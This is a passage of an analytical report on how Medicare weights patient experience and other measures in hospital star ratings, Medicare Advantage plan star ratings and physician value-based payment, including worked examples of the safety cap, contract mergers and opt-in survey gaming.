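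There is little evidence that the weights changed how hospitals behaved. The jump in bonuses for low-spending hospitals in fiscal 2015 could have happened without any change in behaviour, because a formula that starts to reward low spending will pay hospitals that already spent little. Hospitals did have some warning, since CMS published the rule in August 2012 and measured spending from May to December 2013. But in the 2016 Norton draft, the hospitals with the most to gain on spending did not cut it more than others, except among those that owned a nursing facility, rehabilitation unit or home health agency. Those hospitals can influence care after discharge, where much of the variation in spending arises. Keeping a patient's aftercare within the same organization may be good coordination or may mean too little care, and the spending measure can't distinguish the two.

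The missing domains seem even less likely to be deliberate. GAO attributes them to hospitals having too few patients, which is hard to arrange on purpose, although it did not check whether any hospital near the minimum had tried.

Darden and colleagues looked for changes in behaviour more directly, using insurance claims from 2010 to 2015 at 1,386 urban hospitals. They studied this programme and the readmissions penalty together. Hospitals that lost money did not start admitting noticeably different patients or treating them less intensively, but their bills to private insurers rose by 1.4%, or about $183,700 a hospital. Their average relative loss from Medicare was $271,000. A hospital that can recover two-thirds of a penalty this way has less reason either to game the score or to improve its care.

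## The overall hospital star rating and its safety cap

Few patients see the score that sets a hospital's Medicare bonus, but CMS publishes a different composite for them on its Care Compare website. This composite, the Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating, gives each hospital one to five stars. The stars do not set Medicare payments, though hospitals use them in their marketing. The law that bars CMS from setting a minimum standard in the payment score does not apply to the star rating, and since 2026 CMS has kept hospitals with poor safety results from getting five stars.

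### From 52 measures to one to five stars

CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), the transcript of a presentation to hospitals, describes a calculation in nine steps. It starts in 2026 with 52 measures, each of which at least 100 hospitals report. CMS puts them on a common scale by standardising:

*z* = (hospital's result − national average) / standard deviation,

and reverses the sign where a lower result is better, as with infections. A score of 1 means that the hospital did one standard deviation better than average. CMS then sorts the measures into five groups (mortality, safety of care, readmission, patient experience, and timely and effective care) and averages the measures in each. The safety group has eight measures, namely six infection rates, complications after hip and knee replacement, and a composite of other patient safety events. A hospital that reports all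 eight has each of them counted equally.

The last piece of arithmetic is a weighted average:

summary score = 0.22 × (mortality + safety + readmission + patient experience) + 0.12 × timely care.

CMS standardises the group averages a second time before it applies the weights. Medisolv, a software vendor, gives an example with the following group scores.

| Group | Weight | Group score | Contribution |
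|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 22% | −0.70 | −0.15 |
| Safety of care | 22% | 0.23 | +0.05 |
| Readmission | 22% | −0.76 | −0.17 |
| Patient experience | 22% | −1.13 | −0.25 |
| Timely and effective care | 12% | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| Summary score | | | −0.55 |

Survey answers account for nearly half of this hospital's shortfall. If it reached the national average on patient experience and changed nothing else, its summary score would rise to −0.30.

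The second standardisation gives every group the same spread, so the nominal weights are a fair guide to the effective ones, apart from the effect of correlations between the groups. The payment score has no such step, which is partly why spending, whose scores varied widely, moved hospitals up and down so much.

(CMS classes patient experience with timely care as a process group, yet gives it the weight of an outcome. Researchers who have studied the rating call it an outcome. Nobody seems to have settled which it is.)

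When a hospital is missing a measure group, CMS redistributes that group's weight among the others, as it does in the payment score. Patient experience therefore counts for 28% instead of 22% at a hospital with no safety measures. To receive a star rating, a hospital needs at least three measures in each of at least three groups, one of which must be mortality or safety.

CMS then tries to compare similar hospitals by placing each in a peer group based on how many of the five measure groups have at least three measures for that hospital. In 2026, 2,277 hospitals had all five, 749 had four and 177 had three. According to CMS slides from the same presentation, 78% of hospitals with all five groups have at least 100 beds, compared with 7% of those with four. Hospitals with four groups usually lack safety data, since only 48 of the 749 have three safety measures.

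Within each peer group, CMS uses k-means clustering to divide the summary scores into five sets so that each score lies as close as possible to the average of its own set. The top set gets five stars and the bottom set gets one. In 2026, 6% of hospitals got one star, 21% two, 31% three, 30% four and 12% five. The cut-offs depend on how the other hospitals in the peer group did, so a hospital can lose a star in a year when its own results stay the same.

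### Weights from a statistical model

The simple average within each group dates only from 2021. CMS (2016) introduced the ratings with a latent variable model, which assumes that all the measures in a group reflect one hidden quality. The model estimates from the data how closely each measure follows that quality, so measures that correlate more strongly with the rest of the group get more weight.

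This meant CMS did not have to decide whether a bloodstream infection matters more than a failed knee replacement. But weights set this way depend on a statistical pattern that can shift with new data. The risk is greatest in a group whose measures have little in common, such as safety, where one measure came to dominate. Suppose the model puts 90% of the safety group's weight on one of its eight measures. That measure then determines about 20% of the whole rating, nearly as much as all the death rates together, while the other seven share about 2%. If the weight moves to a different measure with next year's data, hospitals that do well on the first and poorly on the second drop sharply without any change in their care.

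The patient experience group already had a 22% weight under this method, as did the mortality, safety and readmission groups. The Association of American Medical Colleges' briefing *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating Methodology for Public Release in CY 2021* (2021) lists three more groups at 4% each, for effectiveness, timeliness and the efficient use of medical imaging.

Technical changes could move many hospitals to a different star rating. In December 2017 CMS altered how it computed the model and stopped trimming extreme summary scores, among other things. The share of hospitals with five stars rose from about 2% to about 10%, according to Open Minds' *Under New CMS Hospital Care Rating Methodology, More Hospitals Earn Highest*. Hospital care could not have improved fast enough to explain that increase.

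In July 2018 CMS confidentially sent hospitals their new star ratings, and some hospitals found that theirs had changed. CMS decided not to publish the new ratings while it looked into the cause and worked on changes to the method, according to its *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Period*.

The 2021 revision replaced the latent variable model with a simple average of measure scores. It merged the three small groups into timely and effective care, weighted at 12%, and kept the other four groups at 22% each. It also introduced peer groups and required hospitals to have mortality or safety data to receive a rating. In the data CMS (2021) used to test that requirement, 125 hospitals lost their rating because of it, including 68 critical access hospitals. CMS also wrote the method into federal regulation, so later changes go through public rulemaking.

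Averaging the measures equally is also a judgment, because it treats every infection rate in the group as equally important, but hospitals can know the weights beforehand. With eight safety measures, each now counts for 2.75% of the rating.

### How much the stars depend on the method

In *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings Using the Current Technical Specification*, Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2022) tested how much the revised ratings depend on choices CMS could reasonably have made differently. They recalculated the 2021 ratings of 3,339 hospitals with three changes, first separately and then together.

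One change gave the five groups equal weights of 20%. Another rearranged the measures into six groups according to which ones were correlated. The third replaced standardising with a fixed scale for each measure, which might matter for measures such as the median time patients spend in the emergency department. The average hospital takes 151 minutes and so gets a *z* of zero, while a hospital at 197 minutes gets about −1. Barclay and colleagues gave full marks to anything under 120 minutes and almost none above 600, reasoning that patients need some minimum time for an assessment and that most of the harm from delay has happened by ten hours. On that scale, 151 minutes scores 99 out of 100.

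| Change to the method | Average move in rank, in centiles | Hospitals whose stars changed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal group weights | 2.6 | 24.5% |
| Measures regrouped by correlation | 6.6 | 31.9% |
| Fixed scales instead of standardising | 15.4 | 55.4% |
| All three varied together, 10,000 simulations | 15.0 | 51.8% |

The weights mattered least, although most of the argument is about them. This is partly because equal weights are close to the ones CMS uses. Switching to equal weights lowers patient experience from 22% to 20%, and the only large change is in timely care, which rises from 12% to 20%. Medicare beneficiaries in Trenaman's survey put about half of the total weight on clinical outcomes, and using their weights would probably change hospitals' ratings more.

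A quarter of hospitals changed stars even though the typical hospital moved less than three percentiles in the ranking. In Barclay and colleagues' figures, about 800 hospitals gained a star and about 20 lost one. Hospitals can only move up in rank by passing others, so most of these changes must come from the clustering algorithm, which set slightly different cutoffs between stars once the scores changed.

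When everything varied together, 39% of five-star hospitals lost their fifth star in the average simulation. Bigger moves were less common, and 79% of hospitals with four or five stars kept one of those two ratings. Barclay and colleagues conclude that a gap between two-star and four-star hospitals may well reflect real differences in performance, but that nobody should assume the same of a one-star gap. They devised the fixed scales themselves, and other researchers would have drawn them differently. The study measures how sensitive the ratings are and cannot establish which version is right.

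### New survey measures under the same 22%

Until 2026, the patient experience group used only HCAHPS, and CMS entered the results as star ratings for eight topics. The 2026 version added five measures from a second survey, of patients who had surgery or another procedure without being admitted. It also split two combined topics, so cleanliness and quietness now count separately, as do the overall rating and willingness to recommend. The group grew from eight measures to 15, but its weight stayed at 22%. Press Ganey's *2026 Stars and Public Reporting* (2026), a survey company's briefing for hospitals, included the new weight of each question on its agenda.

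Since CMS averages the measures in a group, the new weights follow from counting them.

| Share of the patient experience group | 2025 | 2026, with both surveys | 2026, HCAHPS only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication with nurses | 12.5% | 6.7% | 10% |
| Cleanliness and quietness together | 12.5% | 13.3% | 20% |
| Overall ratings and recommendations | 12.5% | 26.7% | 20% |
| All HCAHPS measures | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |

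For a hospital that reports both surveys, inpatients' answers now make up less than 15% of the star rating, down from 22%. Nurse communication counts about half as much as before, while the 0 to 10 rating and the recommendation question have doubled their share. These two questions are the closest to satisfaction, so the group has shifted somewhat from measuring experience toward measuring approval. CMS presented the change as a response to newly available data, and the shift toward approval looks like a side effect.

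CMS also changed the scoring. It used to give each inpatient topic one to five whole stars and standardise those, so a small improvement counted only if it carried the hospital over a star boundary. It now uses linear mean scores, which place every answer on a scale from 0 to 100 and average them. Raising one patient's rating of the hospital from 2 to 8, which earns nothing in the payment score, therefore adds six times as much here as raising another's from 8 to 9. The two federal composites now use answers from the same questionnaire but reward different improvements, and the star rating gives hospitals a reason to attend to their unhappiest patients.

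The additions also let more hospitals qualify. The outpatient surveys alone gave 118 rated hospitals enough measures in the patient experience group, and a new measure of deaths across the whole hospital gave 404 their third mortality measure. The number of rated hospitals rose from 2,891 to 3,203. Of those rated in both years, 53% kept the same stars, 29% went up and 18% went down. Some ratings changed because care got better or worse, and others because of changes in the measures, changes among peer hospitals, or chance.

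### The safety cap

Before 2026, good patient survey scores could make up for poor safety scores without limit. A hospital 0.7 standard deviations below average on safety, roughly where the worst quarter begins, could offset this by scoring 0.7 above average on patient experience. CMS's fact sheet on the rule that changed this, *Calendar Year 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2025), attributes the change to "acute concern" that hospitals in the lowest quartile for safety could still receive five stars.

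In 2026, a hospital in the lowest quartile of the safety group can get no more than four stars. From 2027, a one-star reduction replaces this cap for these hospitals, with a minimum rating of one star. A hospital that would have had five stars therefore gets four, not three. Both rules apply only to hospitals with at least three safety measures, because CMS did not want to take away a star based on little evidence.

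The cap lowered the ratings of only 15 hospitals in 2026, or 0.5% of those rated. The one-star reduction, which is the second stage, will affect many more. Using 2024 data on 2,847 hospitals, CMS estimated that the cap would have lowered 14 ratings and the reduction 459, or 16% of rated hospitals, according to Walker (2026), in *CMS Updates Pay, Price Rules And Adds New Quality Steps For 2026*. CMS said the second stage was meant to have this wider reach because it wanted a higher safety standard for hospitals at every level, not just the few at the top.

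Neither rule applies to hospitals with fewer than three safety measures. Adding up CMS's counts gives 844 such hospitals, about a quarter of the 3,203 rated. Most are small. Of the 385 five-star hospitals, 100 are in the two peer groups where the exempt hospitals are concentrated, so many five-star hospitals have never had to pass the safety test.

A rough calculation gives the size of the penalty. If scores in the five groups were unrelated and followed a bell curve, the summary score would have a standard deviation of

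√(4 × 0.22² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.46,

and the 2026 shares of hospitals at each level would put the star cut-offs around 0.4 apart. To gain 0.4 through a group with a 22% weight, a hospital would have to improve by nearly two standard deviations there. From 2027, slipping from just above the quartile line to just below it will cost the same amount in one step. For a hospital near that line, one more infection could matter more than anything it does about its surveys.

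This is the usual problem with using floors to combine scores. A relative floor adds another, because a quarter of eligible hospitals will always be in the lowest quartile, even if every one of them becomes safer. CMS conceded in its presentation that a hospital could improve and still get a lower rating. It defended the quartile by arguing that no safety measure is close to the point where nearly all hospitals do well, and that the rule should push every hospital, not only the very worst. It also said that only hospitals "demonstrably lagging national trends" would lose out. That claim is too strong, because, as Barclay and colleagues point out, the safety measures seem to capture different and perhaps unrelated things, so a hospital may be in the bottom quarter because of one bad measure out of three, and infection counts at smaller hospitals vary a good deal by chance.

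One merit of the moving cutoff is that hospitals can't aim at it precisely. CMS does not publish the quartile boundaries, though anyone can work them out afterward from the code and data it releases. A hospital that wanted to raise its score by recording infections less thoroughly would not know how many points it needed. But the same infection figures also count toward the payment score and the separate penalty for hospital-acquired conditions, so the total reward for a favourable record has grown.

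CMS does not mark the hospitals that the cap held down, so a reader of Care Compare can't tell a solid four-star hospital from one that scored high enough for five but has a safety problem. Hospitals can tell whether they were capped by comparing their summary score with the published range for each star. The trade news site TechTarget reports that the industry disliked the changes, and that from 2027 a hospital could be perfect in every group except safety and still lose its fifth star.

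Patient experience has kept its nominal weight of 22% through every version of the rating. Safety has the same nominal weight, but a poor safety score can now also limit a hospital's overall rating. High survey scores can no longer earn a fifth star for a hospital in the lowest safety quartile, though they can still raise its rating below that level. In 2027, a hospital in that quartile whose scores would otherwise earn three stars will receive two, and if it improves its survey scores enough to earn four, it will receive three. Asked whether the cap would weaken the other measure groups, a member of the Yale team that runs the ratings for CMS replied that strong results elsewhere could still bring such a hospital four stars.

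In July 2026, CMS (2026) proposed another update to the star method, also to emphasise safety, in its outpatient payment rule for 2027. CMS issued the final rule in early November, as Muoio (2026) reported in *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*, so the 2027 reduction may differ in detail from the one CMS adopted in 2025.

### Whether more stars mean fewer deaths

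Most people who look up a hospital's star rating probably want to know whether they are more likely to survive there. Comparing death rates at one-star and five-star hospitals is a poor test, because the rating includes death rates and some relationship is therefore certain. A fair test would use deaths that the rating leaves out, such as those of later patients or of patients with other conditions. Barclay and colleagues instead studied whether the ratings are stable, and a stable rating can still be a poor predictor of survival.

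Given their weights and the same rough assumptions as before, the mortality and patient experience groups each account for 0.22²/0.46², or about 23%, of the variation in summary scores. If the groups are unrelated, a hospital's stars are therefore as informative about its patients' survey answers as about its death rates. Real groups probably overlap somewhat, since a well-run hospital tends to do well on several, and the stars would then track deaths more closely than they would if the groups were unrelated.

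The same assumptions imply that about one five-star hospital in twenty would be in the lowest quarter for any given measure group with a 22% weight. CMS's safety figures give a similar share. In 2026 the largest peer group had 285 five-star hospitals, and the cap lowered the ratings of 15 hospitals, nearly all of which must have been in that peer group. If mortality behaves like safety, a similar share of five-star hospitals are in the worst quarter for mortality, and neither the cap nor the one-star reduction applies to them.

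## Health plan star ratings, where the weight of patient experience was doubled and then halved

Patient experience has had the same weight in every version of the hospital star rating, so those ratings provide no evidence of what a different weight would do. CMS came closer to testing this in its star ratings for Medicare Advantage plans, where it doubled the weight of members' experience for the 2023 ratings and then halved it for the 2026 ratings.

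Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Medicare pays insurers a monthly amount for each member, and the insurers cover members' care, usually through a network of doctors and hospitals. Insurers can require approval before an expensive treatment, and most plans also cover prescription drugs. Each October, CMS rates each contract from one to five stars. A contract is an agreement with an insurer that may cover several plans and many counties. People can use the stars to choose a plan for the next year, and Medicare uses them to set bonuses.

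### What a fourth star is worth

An insurer bids the amount it needs to cover ordinary Medicare benefits for an average member. CMS compares the bid with a benchmark, which depends on what traditional Medicare spends in the same county. If the bid is lower, the insurer gets its bid plus a rebate, which is a share of the difference. It must spend the rebate on extra benefits or lower costs for members.

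Star ratings affect both parts of this calculation. Tritt and Winters (2026) explain in *When Stars Realign*, written for the actuarial consultancy Wakely, that a rating of four stars or more raises the benchmark by 5%, and that the insurer's share of the difference rises from 50% at three stars to 70% at four and a half. The table applies these percentages to a hypothetical plan that bids $850 a month where the ordinary benchmark is $1,000.

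| Overall rating | Benchmark | Insurer's share of the difference | Monthly payment per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or lower | $1,000 | 50% | $925.00 |
| 3.5 | $1,000 | 65% | $947.50 |
| 4 | $1,050 | 65% | $980.00 |
| 4.5 or 5 | $1,050 | 70% | $990.00 |

The step from 3.5 to 4 stars is worth $32.50 per member per month, or $39 million a year for a contract with 100,000 members. The next half star is worth less than a third of that. In some counties the bonus is doubled, so the step to 4 stars is larger there. An insurer's payment jumps at 4 stars, whereas a hospital's payment rises a little with every point of its score. Medicare has no fixed pool for these bonuses, so the money doesn't come from lower-rated insurers, and Medicare spends more when more plans reach 4 stars.

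The payment comes late. The 2026 ratings, which CMS published in October 2025, mostly describe care in 2024 and set bonuses for 2027.

### Fourteen measures out of 43

A contract that includes drug coverage can have up to 43 measures. CMS turns each result into one to five stars using cut points that it recalculates every year, and then takes a weighted average:

overall rating = sum of (weight × stars) / sum of weights.

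Medicare makes some small adjustments and rounds to the nearest half star, so a contract needs a score of at least 3.75 to get four stars. One of the adjustments, the reward factor, adds as much as 0.4 to the scores of contracts whose stars are both high and consistent across the measures. Like the geometric mean, but to a lesser degree, it penalizes uneven performance, since a contract with a few terrible results gets a smaller reward or none.

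CMS's *2026 Star Ratings Measures and Weights* puts 14 of the 43 measures in the categories for patients' experience, complaints and access. Only eight of the 14 come from a survey, which asks members about things like getting appointments quickly and how they rate the plan. Two come from Medicare's records of complaints about the plan and the share of members who leave it. The other four cover access. Two deal with appeals after the plan refuses to cover something, and two with whether its call centres can provide interpreters and text telephones.

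Each of these 14 measures now has a weight of 2. Process measures, such as whether members had a flu vaccine, have a weight of 1. Most outcome measures have a weight of 3, including blood pressure control, hospital readmissions and whether members keep taking their medicines. Two measures of the contract's own improvement each have a weight of 5.

| Star ratings | Weight of each experience, complaints or access measure | Share of the total, using the 2026 measures |
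|---|---|---|
| Up to 2020 | 1.5 | 30% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 2 | 36% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 4 | 53% |
| 2026 and 2027 | 2 | 36% |

### Why CMS raised the weight and then lowered it

CMS adopted the increase to a weight of 4 in a 2020 rule, arguing that it was important to hear from patients when judging the quality of care. The argument is stronger for an insurer than for a hospital. Members know whether the plan approved an operation, how long they waited for an appointment and whether anyone answered the phone, and these things are a large part of what an insurer does. Blood pressure depends mostly on a doctor and a patient, and the insurer can help only indirectly.

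Insurers argued that a weight of 4 was disproportionate. At that weight, a single check on call centre interpreters counted for more than the share of members whose blood pressure was under control. PQA (2023), a pharmacy quality organisation that summarised the rule reversing the change, reports that most commenters strongly supported the cut because they thought the ratings overemphasised experience, complaints and access. Some valued these measures but did not think they should decide more than half of the rating. CMS agreed, and explained that a weight of 2 would give them more weight than process measures and less than outcomes.

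At a weight of 4, the whole group of 14 measures made up more than half of the total, but the eight survey measures made up only about 30%. The other 23% came from measures of complaints, members leaving their plans, appeals and call centres. Critics who thought satisfaction surveys had taken over the ratings were therefore partly objecting to how CMS had grouped its measures. CMS could have kept the surveys at 4 and reduced the weight of only the call centre and appeals measures, but it gave all 14 the same weight both when it raised the weight and when it lowered it.

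### One plan under both weights

The effect on a contract depends on how its results for the group compare with its other results. The invented contract below reports all 43 measures, does well on service and access, and is ordinary on clinical care.

| Kind of measure | Number | Average stars | Total weight, experience at 4 | Total weight, experience at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member surveys | 8 | 4.0 | 32 | 16 |
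| Complaints and departures | 2 | 4.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Access | 4 | 5.0 | 16 | 8 |
| Process | 19 | 3.0 | 19 | 19 |
| Outcomes | 8 | 3.2 | 20 | 20 |
| Improvement | 2 | 3.5 | 10 | 10 |
| All | 43 | | 105 | 77 |

With patient experience weighted at 4, the weighted stars add up to 400. Dividing by the total weight of 105 gives 3.81, which rounds to four stars. With patient experience weighted at 2, they add up to 278, and dividing by 77 gives 3.61, which rounds to 3.5. The contract loses its bonus although it treated no member differently. At 100,000 members and the earlier bid, the change costs $39 million a year. An insurer with the opposite profile, strong on outcomes and weak on service, could gain a bonus from the same change.

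Halving the weight hardly changed the average contract's score. CMS's *2026 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2025) lists the average stars for every measure, and applying the rating formula to them gives 3.53 with the old weight and 3.47 with the new one. The gap is small because contracts average 3.7 stars on the experience group and about 3.3 on everything else. Within the group, the administrative access measures average 4.1 stars and the surveys only 3.4, so the easy points came mostly from the access measures, and the higher weight let those points offset more clinical weakness.

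Insurers' incentives changed more than the average rating did. Raising one survey measure by a star added 0.038 to the rating at the old weight and adds 0.026 at the new one. Raising blood pressure control by a star added 0.029 before and adds 0.039 now. If the two were equally hard to improve, which they probably aren't, an insurer would have preferred to work on the survey measure from 2023 to 2025 and would prefer to work on blood pressure control now.

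It is hard to tell whether members had a better experience in the years when it counted most. The average for the eight survey measures was 3.4 stars in 2023, 2025 and 2026. But CMS resets the cut points every year, and a contract's survey stars depend heavily on how it compares with other contracts. If every insurer had improved by the same amount, the average would have stayed the same. The stars therefore can't show whether the heavier weight worked, which is a serious limitation in a scheme that pays for improvement.

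### The eleven measures that CMS is removing

CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule*, issued on April 2, 2026, removes 11 more measures, three from the 2028 ratings and eight from the 2029 ratings. CMS had proposed to remove 12, but it kept an eye examination measure for people with diabetes.

CMS classes only two of the 11 measures being removed as patient experience measures, the ratings of customer service and of health care quality. But six others are weighted the same as patient experience measures. These are complaints, members leaving, both appeals measures and both call centre measures. Eight of the 11 are therefore among the 14 measures whose weight CMS had just halved. The table shows each part's share of the total weight, and its 2029 row assumes only the changes announced so far.

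| Ratings | Member surveys | Complaints and departures | Access | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 4, with the 2026 measures | 30% | 8% | 15% | 53% |
| 2026 | 21% | 5% | 10% | 36% |
| 2027 | 20% | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| 2029 | 19% | 0% | 0% | 19% |

The group's share will fall almost as much between 2027 and 2029 as it did when CMS halved the weight. The surveys will keep nearly all of their share because their weight and the total weight will both shrink. Outcome measures will gain the most, rising from 26% in 2026 to about 38% in 2029.

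CMS's main reason, according to PQA (2026), is that insurers do so well on many of these measures that the cut points are very close together. Some measures also rest on few cases, so a few appeals can change a contract's stars. CMS will keep publishing the results on a separate page and monitoring insurers' compliance. Its panel of technical experts had wanted to keep the set as large as possible, so that no single measure could sway a rating, and had suggested considering how easy each measure is to game.

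Some commenters feared that the change would weaken oversight, and one warned that it would shift attention away from the day-to-day experiences on which members' trust depends. Others wanted CMS to go further and rely less on surveys, because the samples are small and the results fluctuate. The loss of the complaints and departures measures seems the most questionable part. The survey goes to current members, so someone who quit a plan after it refused a treatment will not answer for that plan. Polite service can also improve survey answers more easily than it can prevent departures.

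The new depression measure that joins the star ratings in 2029 will average two rates, the share of members a plan screens and the share of those with a positive result who get follow-up care. Commenters pointed out that a plan may find it easier to follow up if it screens fewer people. CMS replied that such a plan would score lower on screening, but its average could still be higher. A plan that screens 80% and follows up 50% averages 65%, while one that screens 60% and follows up 80% averages 70%. CMS will publish the two rates separately and watch for problems.

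### Why fewer stars could still cost more

CMS estimates that the star changes will cost Medicare $18.6 billion from 2027 to 2036, or 0.21% of its payments to insurers (*CMS finalizes 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D rule*, Becker's Payer Issues). The Medicare Rights Center, a patient advocacy group, says the changes mean "fewer hurdles" for insurers seeking bonuses. But Tritt and Winters expect the average rating to fall from 4.02 stars in 2026 to 3.78 in 2029 and payments to fall by 1.2%.

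These estimates use different starting points. The same rule cancelled a planned reward for contracts that serve disabled or low-income members well, and it kept the existing reward factor instead. CMS measures the cost against a future in which the new reward had gone ahead. Tritt and Winters start from the actual 2026 ratings, which already include the old reward factor, so their estimate reflects only the removed measures and other scheduled changes. The $18.6 billion is therefore the cost of the whole package. On its own, removing the 11 measures would probably save money, since CMS expected it to lower ratings.

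In CMS's simulation of the package, 63% of contracts kept their rating, 24% lost half a star and 13% gained half a star. Four percent of contracts gained a bonus and 3% lost one. Insurers also objected that CMS dropped the planned reward after the 2024 and 2025 measurement years had ended, when some insurers had already spent money on the members the reward covered. CMS answered that it was not changing any rating already issued.

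### The 2027 ratings

CMS published the 2027 ratings on October 8, 2026, and they will set bonuses for 2028. According to CMS's *2027 Star Ratings Measures and Weights*, each experience, complaints and access measure keeps its weight of 2. Their combined share of the total weight falls to 35% only because two outcome measures, on members' physical and mental health, rose from a weight of 1 to 3.

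In CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2026), 188 of 508 contracts with drug coverage (37%) have four stars or more. The share of contracts at that level was 44% in the 2026 ratings as CMS later revised them, and 40% as first released. The share of members in these contracts rose from 67% to 71% over the same period, so the contracts with four stars or more are now larger on average.

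Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Humana soars, Alignment plummets in 2027 Medicare Advantage star ratings*, calculates that the share of the insurer Humana's members in contracts with at least four stars went from 41% to 93% in one year. Care for half of its members can't have improved that abruptly. Because the bonus depends on whether a contract scores above or below 3.75, modest changes in a few very large contracts can produce swings like this.

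### Moving members into a better contract

Because the bonus is awarded to the contract, an insurer could once get it much faster by merging a low-rated contract into a high-rated one than by improving the low-rated one. The surviving contract kept its rating, and the transferred members counted from then on as members of a highly rated contract.

If an insurer merges a three-star contract with 60,000 members into a four-star contract with 300,000, the monthly payment for each of the 60,000 members rises from $925 to $980, using the bid and benchmark from earlier. That adds nearly $40 million a year, even if the members' doctors and benefits and the insurer's phone lines stay the same. The new members' results would lower the merged contract's rating once they entered the data, but that took time, and the insurer could then merge the whole contract into another highly rated one. The ratings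 also became less useful to the public, because a rating that covered distant states told people little about the plan in their own county.

MedPAC, which advises Congress, objected to the practice and in 2018 recommended that CMS rate the contracts as though the merger had not taken place. Congress chose a milder remedy in that year's Bipartisan Budget Act. For mergers approved from January 2019, the surviving contract's rating must reflect an enrolment-weighted average of the contracts involved. CMS applies this average to the scores on individual measures. It does not calculate the improvement measures in the first year after a merger, and the April 2026 rule adds instructions for cases where one of the contracts has no data for a measure.

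Averaging removes the profit from the largest mergers, but rounding keeps some smaller ones profitable. If CMS averaged the stars by enrollment in the invented case, the merged contract would get 3.83, which still rounds to four, and all 360,000 members would earn the bonus. The four-star contract could absorb up to 100,000 three-star members before the average fell below 3.75, the lowest average that rounds to four. With 200,000 it would drop to 3.6, and the insurer would lose the bonus on everyone. An insurer can therefore still gain by merging a small, low-rated contract into a large, high-rated one, whereas it would have gained nothing under MedPAC's proposal.

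The weight of patient experience had almost no effect on the mergers or on Congress's response. Insurers were already merging contracts when each experience measure had a weight of 1.5, and Congress acted before CMS raised the weight to 2 and then 4. A merger carried over the entire rating, surveys and outcomes together, so balancing one against the other within the composite gave no protection. The weights could affect only which contracts had enough stars to be worth merging into.

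## Doctors' practices that chose whether patient surveys counted

For several years, large doctors' practices in traditional Medicare could choose whether the patient survey counted towards their score. This was simpler than an insurer's option of merging contracts, which changed which members a rating covered.

The scheme, the Value-Based Payment Modifier, adjusted a practice's Medicare payments according to its quality of care and spending per patient. Medicare introduced it in 2013 as a voluntary programme and extended it in stages until, by 2017, it applied even to doctors working alone. Early adjustments were small. *Payment Reform*, a review for gynaecological cancer specialists, gives a maximum bonus of about 2% of Medicare fees and a maximum penalty of about 1%. But the penalties funded the bonuses, so practices could not know in advance how much a good score would earn them. In 2017,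 69 practices received bonuses worth more than 77% of their ordinary Medicare payments, according to MedPAC's *Moving beyond the Merit-based Incentive Payment System* (2018).

Some measures in the quality score were compulsory, and a practice could add others, including the patient survey. The survey was similar to HCAHPS but was for people who see a doctor outside hospital, and it asked about things like getting timely appointments and how well the doctor communicates. A separate programme, the Physician Quality Reporting System, required practices with 100 or more clinicians to publish their survey results from 2014 or pay a penalty. These practices could still keep the results out of the quality score, which affected their pay, but if they included any of the 11 survey scores, they had to include them all.

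### What the option does to a score

In a hypothetical example, two practices each average 50 out of 100 on their quality measures other than the patient survey. When the survey counts, it makes up a fifth of the quality score.

| Practice | Other measures | Survey | Score if the survey must count | Score if the practice chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 70 | 54 | 54 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 46 | 50 |

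The choice halves the gap between the two practices and raises their average score from 50 to 52, although no patient gets better care. If the survey must count, raising B's survey score from 30 to 40 adds two points to its overall score. If B can leave the survey out, the same improvement adds nothing, and B gains only once its survey score passes 50, its average on everything else. Optional inclusion therefore has the opposite effect to a geometric mean, and removes the reward for improving where patients are unhappiest.

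The example also shows that a practice should include its survey scores whenever they are better than its own other results. How they compare with other practices' survey scores matters less.

### What 301 large practices did

Roberts, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patient Experiences and Assessment of Gaming Among Large Clinician Practices*, followed 301 practices that started publishing survey results in 2014 or 2015 and also published them in 2016. The practices averaged 431 clinicians and about 10,000 traditional Medicare patients. Across the years observed, the practices counted the survey in their payment score about two-thirds of the time.

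The team ranked the practices by their average survey score in the first year and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth.

| Share counting the survey | Top fifth | Bottom fifth | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 78.9% | 65.9% | 13.0 (−3.9 to 29.8) |
| Two years later | 96.3% | 67.9% | 28.4 (9.4 to 47.5) |

(The article prints the first lower bound as 3.9 without the minus sign, but its *p*-value of 0.13 means that the interval must include zero.)

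Practices learned each year's survey scores only after it was too late to count them for that year. In the first year they had no earlier scores to go on when they chose, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Two years later they had seen earlier scores, which predicted later ones well because a practice's results were correlated from year to year. By then nearly every practice in the top fifth counted the survey.

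Roberts and colleagues call this consistent with gaming, and it fits the form of gaming in which a provider chooses what gets counted. They also cite a study of the programme's first year, when practices could choose whether their pay would depend on performance. Practices with better scores were more likely to choose performance-based pay.

Another possible explanation is that practices that take patients' opinions seriously both score well on the survey and want it to count, without calculating the benefit. This might partly explain the 13-point gap in the first year. It does not obviously explain why the gap grew, but the evidence for that growth is weaker. Only the 140 practices that started in 2014 could have a result two years later, so the second row is probably based on fewer than 30 practices in each group. Judging by the width of the two intervals, the increase of about 15 points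 could be due to chance.

About two-thirds of practices in the bottom fifth of survey scores still counted their survey results. If they were trying to game the composite score, this was a poor way to do it, except for any that had even worse results on other measures. Roberts and colleagues ranked practices by survey scores alone, so they can't distinguish those exceptions from practices that were careless or principled. They suggest that uncertainty discouraged strategic choices, since payment depended on a composite of many measures and on how other practices did.

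When a practice with good survey results includes them and one with bad results leaves them out, the composite no longer shows that difference. The practices' reasons matter more for judging them than for the score. The 32% of low scorers that opted out were also the practices whose patients had the most to gain from an incentive to improve.

### Making practices publish the results

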